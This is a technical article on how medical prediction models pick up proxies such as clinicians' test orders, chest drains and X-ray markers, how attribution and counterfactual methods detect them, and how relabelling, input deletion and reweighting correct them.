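| Abnormal, lactate ordered | 75 | 75 | 47% | 47% |
| Abnormal, no order | 5 | 15 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Normal, lactate ordered | 5 | 15 | 2.4% | 47% |
| Normal, no order | 15 | 795 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.85, and they give the same prediction for 960 of the 1,000 patients. A network trained on both inputs could end up close to either model, and its test score would not show which. If the hospital began ordering lactate for everyone, the AUROC of the model based on orders would fall to 0.5, while that of the model based on vital signs would stay at 0.85.

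The other 40 patients show which signal a model relies on. To find such patients in real data, a developer can classify each patient as high or low risk with the values model and again with the actions model. In each of the two groups where the models disagree, the developer then compares the combined model's average prediction with the observed outcome rate. In the table, the true risk in both groups is 25%. A combined model that predicts 5% for patients with abnormal vital signs and no order is relying on the orders, so it underestimates the risk for patients whom no doctor has yet worried about.

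These groups are often small, so the estimates need confidence intervals. Some outcomes, unlike death, also depend on testing. A patient whose creatinine nobody measures can't receive a creatinine-based diagnosis of kidney injury, so a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

The preprint studied the disagreement by calculating Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs, for the combined sepsis model. It added up the absolute Shapley values for admission facts, measured values and ordering in four types of patient.

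| Type of patient | Admission facts | Values | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and ordering both abnormal | 29.1% | 30.3% | 40.6% |
| Abnormal values, few orders | 30.1% | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| "Deceptively normal" values | 26.5% | 53.8% | 19.7% |
| Values and ordering both normal | 40.1% | 42.1% | 17.8% |

Ordering therefore had a larger share than the measured values in two of the four types, even though adding it hardly improved the model's AUROC. This is good evidence against using the AUROC to measure reliance. But the shares use absolute values, so they don't show whether ordering raised or lowered the predicted risk. For patients with abnormal values and few orders, the 37.7% may come largely from ordering lowering the risk, which would be the dangerous case, but the shares can't confirm this. Shapley values can also split the credit between correlated inputs somewhat arbitrarily.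 The four types together contain 80,665 patients, more than the number of admissions in the test set, so some of the attributions must describe patients outside it.

The researchers also tested whether the combined model's uncertainty estimates were reliable. They used conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of plausible outcomes (died, survived or both) instead of a single risk. They set a threshold on other patients so that the sets should contain the true outcome 90% of the time, and on average the sets met this coverage target. However, coverage was 74.1% for death and 75.0% for sepsis among the quarter of patients with the most test ordering, and about 99% for both among the quarter with the least. Using a separate threshold for each quarter brought coverage back to within about one percentage point of 90%.

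Coverage can be low among heavily tested patients even if the model doesn't rely on test ordering. These patients are presumably sicker, and a single threshold tends to fail in groups where a normally rare outcome is common. Whatever the cause, low coverage means that a hospital relying on the overall figure of 90% would be overconfident about the patients its doctors are most worried about, which is reason enough to report coverage and calibration by intensity of testing.

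### Predictions made before clinicians acted

A model may predict an illness well only after staff have recognised it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in the Epic sepsis model, a commercial tool built into the records software of many American hospitals. They studied the first version, a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes and uses antibiotic prescriptions as one of its inputs.

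The data came from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The researchers took the highest score in each stay up to each of three cut-off times. The most lenient cut-off was discharge. A stricter one was when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The strictest was the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

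| Scores included | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any suspicious order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 comes from excluding scores that the model produced after the patient already had sepsis, so it has little to do with clinicians' actions. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does bear on the model's reliance on those actions, and the type of order made a difference. The AUROC was 0.61 when the researchers stopped counting scores at the first order for fluids, but 0.53 when they stopped at the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis.

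Still, the second fall overstates how much the model relied on orders, because earlier predictions are harder for any model. The patients' records contained a median of 22 orders at the first suspicious order and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore trained a comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, which is about three-fifths of the Epic model's fall of 0.15. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the orders contributed to the Epic model's AUROC.

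The scoring method may explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours into the stay, and usually had a suspicious order before that. Patients without sepsis went home after a median of 86 hours, and those who never had a suspicious order could contribute scores for the whole stay. The highest of 250 scores tends to exceed the highest of 15, even if the two patients are equally ill. Cutting all stays to comparable lengths would remove this effect. The choice of method matters a good deal in this field. For example, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for Epic's first model.

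Stopping an evaluation at the formal onset of sepsis is not strict enough for a tool meant to warn clinicians. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A model could therefore predict sepsis six hours before onset and still alert clinicians after they would have begun treatment. An evaluation can also measure how long before onset the alert fires. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, reports a median warning time of zero minutes for the first version of Epic's model.

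A model can pass this test. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the revised Epic model had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians recognized sepsis at four hospital systems, only slightly below its ordinary scores. The result can also depend on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping before blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly under one definition and not at all under two others. A developer should therefore repeat the test with each plausible definition and each type of order. Each test should include a comparison model without orders, because a fall in AUROC could come from reliance on clinicians or from the difficulty of predicting early.

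## Finding proxies with attributions, altered inputs and concept tests

A developer can delete the column for test orders from a hospital record, but there is no such column for the scanner or chest drain in an X-ray. Even in tabular records, developers can only remove the proxies that somebody has thought of. Finding an unlisted proxy takes two steps. First, the developer needs a candidate, which might come from a bright patch on a heatmap or a doctor's remark about a generated image. Then the developer has to check that the model uses it, preferably by changing only that candidate and recording how the prediction changes. Most interpretability tools are better at one of these steps than the other.

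### Shapley values

Shapley values, which divide a prediction among a model's inputs, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For input i, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The formula adds input i to each set, records how much the prediction changes, and averages over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. Two inputs can arrive in only two orders, so

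φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The values always add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v when an input is unknown. In the earlier example of vital signs and lactate orders, a model that uses only the orders predicts 47.1% for a patient with an order and 2.4% for anyone else. Suppose a patient has abnormal vital signs and an order. One method fills in an unknown input with values from all 1,000 patients, 17% of whom have an order. Another uses only patients who match on the known inputs, and 88% of those with abnormal vital signs have an order.

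| | Filled in from all patients | Filled in from matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, nothing known | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Only vital signs known | 10.0% | 41.8% |
| Only order known | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Both known | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Shapley value of vital signs | 0 points | 15.9 points |
| Shapley value of order | 37.1 points | 21.2 points |

The model ignores vital signs, but the second method gives them over 40% of the credit because abnormal vital signs make an order likely. A clinician who saw that result could wrongly conclude that the model relies heavily on physiology. To find out which inputs a model uses, a developer should fill in unknown inputs with values drawn from all patients. But this creates combinations of inputs that were rare or absent in the training data, and the model's predictions for them may be erratic.

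Shapley values work well for finding possible proxies when every input has a name. A clinician can read the ranked list and question any input with no obvious connection to the outcome, such as the code for a corneal injury in the model that predicted death. However, the values do not show why an input matters. A lactate result's Shapley value may reflect the measured level or the fact that someone ordered the test.

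### Saliency maps

Individual pixels have no such names. A saliency map gives each pixel an attribution and displays the attributions as a heatmap over the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used one kind, Expected Gradients, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which a journal published in 2021. For pixel i of image x,

φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

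where f is the model's output, x′ is a comparison image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images in the proportion α and measures how much a tiny change to pixel i of the blend would change the output. It multiplies that by the difference between the two images at pixel i, then averages over many comparison images and blends. The researchers took their comparison images from patients without COVID-19.

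They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays the way several well-known studies had. In the first dataset, the 112,120 negative X-rays came from the NIH and the 408 positive ones came from journal figures and websites, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. In a second dataset, both the positive and negative X-rays came from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other.

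The saliency maps helped to explain the fall without anyone having to list possible proxies in advance. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the journal figures, the image edges and the diaphragm.

A heatmap shows where the model is sensitive but not why. A bright patch over the shoulder could reflect the patient's position, the density of the bone or the exposure of the image. A proxy that affects every pixel, such as contrast, has no location to highlight. Developers also tend to look at too few heatmaps. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that some groups who built COVID-19 detectors presented only one to three heatmaps each.

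### Altered and generated images

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray to check whether the networks used them. The swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's by more. Copying a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. DeGrave reports that both effects also appeared in random samples of 20 X-rays.

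This is much better evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers changed the suspected proxy and left the lungs alone. They also needed the control, because a pasted patch makes any X-ray look odd. The same approach works for other kinds of data. *PhysioTRACE*, for example, changed the reference of an EEG. Investigators can also alter the patient's appearance. DeGrave describes a test of a skin-cancer system approved for the European market, in which investigators drew on the skin with surgical ink, compared the outputs before and after, and found that the system relied partly on the ink.

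Generative models can suggest candidate proxies to test with manual edits. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained a pair of networks known as a CycleGAN, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The networks learned to produce images that a separate network could not distinguish from real ones, and that could be translated back to the original. They changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the images.

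After the CycleGAN translated the images, the COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned each image to its new class, and their AUROC against the original labels fell from 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14. The classifiers must therefore have relied on something the CycleGAN changed. But the CycleGAN learned the differences between two sets of images without using the classifiers, so its changes to the borders show only that a classifier could use the borders.

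In a later study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five dermatology systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They used a generative model to produce counterfactuals, versions of an image altered to change the classifier's output, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), covers both ordinary photographs and images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

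The systems relied on some features that dermatologists use, such as patterns of pigment within the lesion. They also relied on two features that DeGrave and colleagues consider potentially undesirable, the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image. A heatmap would probably miss a proxy like colour balance, because it affects the whole image. The texture of the surrounding skin is harder to judge, because it can show sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma.

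A physician's description is still an interpretation, because a generated image may differ from the original in several ways at once. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a way to reduce this problem by freezing the classifier, training an image generator alongside it, and identifying separate attributes that affect the prediction. The researchers then vary one attribute at a time and ask a panel of experts from several disciplines to propose explanations. They tried this on photographs of the eye and on chest X-rays, including a classifier that predicts a patient's race. Each of the panel's explanations is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

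In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated images from real ones. This realism makes it less likely that the classifier is reacting to a flaw in the generated image, but the image may still differ from the original in more than one property.

### Concept directions

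A developer who already suspects a proxy can look for it inside the network using a concept direction, which is a direction in a layer's activations along which a named concept varies. To fit one for chest drains, the developer collects X-rays with and without drains, computes their activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form the direction. All the images should come from patients with the same diagnosis. Otherwise the direction will capture both drains and pneumothorax, because the two usually occur together.

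Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, prefer an alternative that copes better with noise:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where a is the activation and q is 1 for images with a drain and 0 for the rest. With a yes-or-no label, this equals the average activation with a drain minus the average activation without one.

The sensitivity of the prediction to the concept is the dot product

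S = ∇f(a) · v

where f is the part of the network after the chosen layer and ∇f(a) lists how much its output changes with each number in the activation. Suppose that a layer has only two numbers. Among patients with pneumothorax, the average activation is (3, 1) with a drain and (1, 1) without. The direction is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one. If the gradient for some image is (0.4, 0.9), the sensitivity is 0.4 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4, so a small step along the drain direction raises the output by about 0.4 times its length. If the gradient is (0, 0.9), the sensitivity is zero. The layer still distinguishes images with drains from images without them, but the rest of the network does not use the difference for that image.

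Because the gradient applies to one image, researchers usually compute the sensitivity for many images and report how often it is positive, as in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV assumes that a single direction represents the concept well, and DeGrave left it out of his audits partly because he doubted this. It also needs a named concept and labelled examples, so it can check a suspected proxy but cannot suggest a new one. Once a direction is known, one way to correct the model is to remove that direction from the activations.

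### Clustering attributions

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts thousands of heatmaps into groups to look for proxies that nobody has listed in advance. If a model detects some pneumothoraces by the drain and others by the edge of the lung, its heatmaps should fall into two groups, even if the drains aren't labelled. Delzer and Bender describe the steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image, and usually shrink it.
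2. Calculate the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Keep only the links between near neighbours and set the rest to zero.
3. Form the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S holds the similarities and D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates.
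4. Group the heatmaps by these coordinates with an ordinary clustering method.
5. Look at images from each group and decide what the model is using.

In a demonstration with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps of the zeros formed two clusters, one where the network used colour and one where it used shape. Attributions from a deeper layer can also separate concepts that overlap in the image, such as colour and texture, an advantage over viewing heatmaps one by one.

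The method still depends on a person recognising what a cluster has in common, and it needs enough examples of each strategy. Delzer and Bender tested it on small datasets in which the proxy almost always matched the label, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. This is a serious weakness in medicine, where the most revealing cases, such as untreated pneumothoraces, may be rare in the data.

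### When a model encodes an attribute but does not use it

Researchers often test for an attribute such as age by freezing a network and training a small model to predict age from its activations. If that succeeds, the network encodes age. But a layer can hold information that the prediction doesn't use, as the second gradient in the chest-drain example shows. Encoding can also be incidental, since a network whose task justifies measuring the heart and bones will probably hold some information about age.

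In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues devised a test of whether the encoding matters. They trained networks on NIH chest X-rays to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They could predict age from the networks' activations with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

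The researchers then added a second output that predicted age, and varied its influence on the shared layers. A positive weight encouraged those layers to encode age, and a negative weight discouraged it. They trained 125 models, using 25 weights with five random starts each. For each model, they measured how well its activations predicted age. They also measured unfairness, defined as how much the model's error rates changed with the patient's age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, unfairness should rise as the encoding becomes stronger. A larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding, so a shortcut appears as a negative correlation between that error and unfairness.

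| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, ages balanced | Close to 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age difference increased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The results for effusion are convincing because Brown and colleagues strengthened and weakened the link between age and disease themselves, and the correlation changed as expected. The results also show that how well a model encodes age reveals little on its own about how much its error rates vary with age. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the data with the increased age difference.

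The acne model encoded age strongly and had very unequal error rates, but the correlation between the two was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the unequal error rates, and suggested differences in how the condition looks or in label quality. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a result just short of significance is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, and the acne correlation of −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

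In another experiment, the test showed that models for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Some of the 125 models were fairer than the original and no less accurate. However, the test requires a label for the attribute and the training of many models. It also detects only whether a shortcut is present in that training set-up and doesn't measure its strength.

### Evidence that explanations can mislead

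Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut the user does not know about. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and created shortcuts by adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check directly whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class.

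Researchers could find the tag with saliency maps when they knew where to look. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from models that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily raise a false alarm. No saliency method reliably revealed when a model relied on the blurred background.

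To test the case of an unknown signal, the researchers compared the two kinds of model on images without the tag and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. Their results support this less clearly than they suggest. The maps did differ on hand X-rays, where similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But a developer normally has just one model and no clean version to compare it with, so the difference would be hard to notice.

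TCAV did better in one respect. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms for normal models. But it missed the blur even when they tested for it, and tests of other concepts did not indicate any of the three signals.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). When participants did not know about possible spurious signals, the median rating for spurious models was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. When participants knew about the signals, only those who used TCAV rejected the spurious models, with a median rating of 2. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model, but the study does not show how radiologists would do with images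 from their own field.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful view, proposing that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals, and offers a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, since a statistical difference between explanations is easier to obtain than a warning that a busy developer would notice and understand.

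### Testing an explanation as a hypothesis

One response to these problems is to treat an explanation as a claim that an experiment could refute. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue that a heatmap is only a measurement, and that an explanation is a statement in ordinary language that predicts the model's output on new images.

The researchers tried this on a model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer from microscope slides. Earlier analyses had suggested that aggressive tumour tissue and tumour cells growing into fat raised the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lowered it. The researchers moved a small window across a slide so that it gradually took in one of these features, and tracked how the score changed. Fat cells among tumour cells raised it, as predicted. Healthy glands also raised it, which contradicted the earlier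 analyses. Immune cells raised it in one example but lowered it in many other places.

Moving the window keeps the tissue realistic, but it removes tissue on one side while adding tissue on the other, so the effect of a single feature is harder to isolate than with an edit that changes only that feature. The researchers also chose the locations by hand, which is acceptable for finding counterexamples but not for estimating how often the explanation is right.

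To compare whole explanations, Schirris and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, describe 132 patches of tissue. GPT-4o then used each description and a proposed explanation to predict whether the risk model's score was high or low. Predictions using a detailed explanation had an AUROC of 0.62, as did those using a crude one that mentioned only tumour cells and immune cells. An absurd explanation about cows and camels gave 0.55, and reversing the crude one gave 0.38. The method can therefore identify a reversed explanation, but it could not show that the detailed explanation was better than the crude one. GPT-4o's mistakes in reading tissue may be part of the reason.

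### When interpretability is needed

If the proxy is known and labelled, a developer often doesn't need these tools. For chest drains, the developer can split the test set by whether a drain is present. A model that relies on drains will miss more pneumothoraces in patients without one and raise more false alarms in patients who have a drain for another reason. DeGrave notes that such subgroup analyses first revealed the problem with drains.

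Splitting the test set by whether a drain is present does not fully establish why a model misses more untreated pneumothoraces. They may be smaller and therefore harder to see, in which case even a model that ignores drains would miss more of them. Erasing the drain from some images and rerunning the model would help to separate the two explanations. If nobody has labelled the drains, a radiologist can label a few hundred test images, which is usually easier than interpreting a network.

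Saliency maps, generated images and clustering can all suggest candidates for an unknown proxy, but so can simpler methods. A developer can ask the staff who take the images how their routines differ, review the model's most confident errors, or train a small model on only the scanner type, hospital and time of day. If that small model predicts the outcome well, those details deserve a closer look. Generated images have the clearest advantage when the proxy is an unrecorded visual property, such as the colour balance of a skin photograph.

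DeGrave, Janizek and Lee go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their external test had already shown that the COVID-19 networks were unreliable, so the tools were mainly useful for finding out why. A better argument for their position is that external testing can miss some shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 model could use either one there and keep part of its score. But once someone suspects sex or beam direction, they can check for it by splitting the test set by that factor.

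Requiring developers to report which candidate proxies they considered, and the result of altering each one, would be more useful than requiring saliency maps. The maps would not solve this problem, since experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that reviewers could overlook a shortcut in them or see one that isn't there. Developers should also label the confirmed proxies in the test set, because they will need those labels to judge whether a correction has worked.

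## Correcting the labels, inputs and training data

The simplest way to correct a model is to change what it learns from and then retrain it. A developer can replace the outcome label, delete inputs, or change how much each patient counts during training. Some of these corrections require retraining the whole network, but retraining only its last layer is sometimes enough.

### Replacing the label

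The label should be corrected first, because better inputs cannot help a model trained to predict the wrong outcome. American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm, which predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

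The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to calculate a score for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, a primary care doctor considered whether it would help.

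*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed a problem. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the algorithm's scores with the patients' health and found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

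Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They went to hospital and emergency departments more often but had fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap between illness and cost to unequal access to care, which leads to less spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore still rank Black patients too low for how ill they are.

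To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They swapped a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until no such pair remained. This raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new label would probably change the selection less, because the swaps used illnesses recorded in the current year, which an algorithm would have to predict from the previous year's claims.

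The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version of the model whose label combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. The new label raises the scores of patients with many illnesses and low spending, so more of the sicker Black patients reach the threshold. The change reduced the bias on one measure by 86%, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

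This is a large improvement for a change that needs no interpretability tools, but the new label, a count of chronic conditions, probably still understates need where access to care is poor, because patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. Developers can compare candidate labels before they train a full model. The study of racial biases in health care datasets tested a method called AEquity on this problem, using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

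The choice of inputs matters more if a developer can't replace a biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem with the same example. An input that mainly reflects access to care, such as type of insurance, can improve predictions of cost but worsen the ranking of patients by need.

### Deleting an input

Deleting a proxy from the inputs may achieve little if other inputs contain the same information. Kusner and Loftus describe the general problem in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In their example, the developers of a tool for parole decisions might delete ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing.

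Jenna Wiens, who worked on the Michigan evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, thinks some of the inputs it takes from hospital records may encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) gives blood cultures and antibiotics as examples. If antibiotic orders were removed from the inputs, the model could still pick up that suspicion from blood cultures.

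Deleting a proxy can change little, as Hospital A from the earlier lactate example shows. Doctors there suspected sepsis in 80% of septic patients and 10% of the others. Suppose they also order blood cultures for 90% of the patients they suspect and 2% of the rest, so that 72.4% of septic patients and 10.8% of the others get cultures. If the developer deletes the lactate order and retrains the model on culture orders, the AUROC falls only from 0.85 to 0.81, and nearly all of the model's remaining performance still comes from the doctors' suspicion.

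A small fall in the score after deleting a proxy can mean either that the proxy never mattered or that another input has replaced it.

As a check, the developer can train a model to predict the deleted proxy from the remaining inputs. In the example, culture orders predict lactate orders with an AUROC of 0.94. The developer can then identify which inputs predict the proxy and decide separately whether to delete each one. Low blood pressure will also predict a lactate order, but that is no reason to delete blood pressure from the inputs.

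Removing a proxy from an image is harder because the developer has to erase part of the picture. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, so masking the metal token would not have removed that information. Boland and colleagues note that cropping requires someone to know where the shortcut is, and that masking regions at random may hide a small sign of disease.

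### Epic's revised sepsis model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began revising its sepsis model in February 2021, and it released the new version in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which relied on company documents, Epic reduced the model's reliance on a proxy (antibiotic orders), adopted a more common definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. Epic also replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees.

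The revised model still uses clinicians' actions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication administration and procedures among its inputs. The label also depends on clinicians. The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and failing organs, and researchers usually identify the suspicion by looking for a culture order and antibiotics. Even a model built only on vital signs would therefore partly learn to predict what doctors are about to order.

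The best comparison of the two versions is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model finds 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

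The revised version was better at every site and every threshold, and it kept most of its AUROC on predictions made before clinicians acted. But the study can't show how much of the gain came from relying less on antibiotic orders, because Epic changed the inputs, the label, the algorithm and the local training together. The evaluation also used the Sepsis-3 definition, which favours the version trained on it. To isolate the effect of the inputs, Epic would have to train the new model twice on the same patients and label, once with clinicians' orders as inputs and once without.

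Between four and eight patients set off an alert for each one who had sepsis. The score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply adopt another's threshold. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients became septic very early, and the study didn't measure how well the model would detect them.

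A review by Northwell Health researchers found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, according to TechTarget. The review searched for studies from January 2018 onwards, more than four years before Epic revised the model, so its average is a poor guide to the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

### Reweighting the training images

If the proxy is part of an image, the developer can leave it there and change the training data so that the proxy no longer predicts the disease. Chest drains are one such proxy for pneumothorax. A network trained on NIH X-rays detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, according to an earlier study cited by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. *Detecting Shortcuts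 in Medical Images* (2022) also found that performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains, both in the NIH data and CheXpert, another large X-ray collection.

Suppose that a training set has 2,000 X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. The developer divides them into four groups by disease and drain, and gives each image in group g the weight

w = N / (4 × n_g)

where N is the total number of images and n_g is the number in the group. During training, the loss for each image is multiplied by its weight.

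| Group | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 900 | 0.56 | 500 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 950 | 0.53 | 500 |

Before weighting, 95% of patients with a drain have pneumothorax, compared with 10% of those without one. A rule that looks only at the drain reduces the average logarithmic loss from 0.693 to 0.263. After weighting, 50% of each group has pneumothorax, so a rule that looks only at the drain no longer reduces the loss. The network can then lower its loss only by using other features of the image, such as the edge of the collapsed lung.

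A drawback of this weighting is that 50 images carry a quarter of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 497, so the weighted data are about as informative as 500 equally weighted images. A large network may also fit the 50 images by memorising them, without learning anything about lungs.

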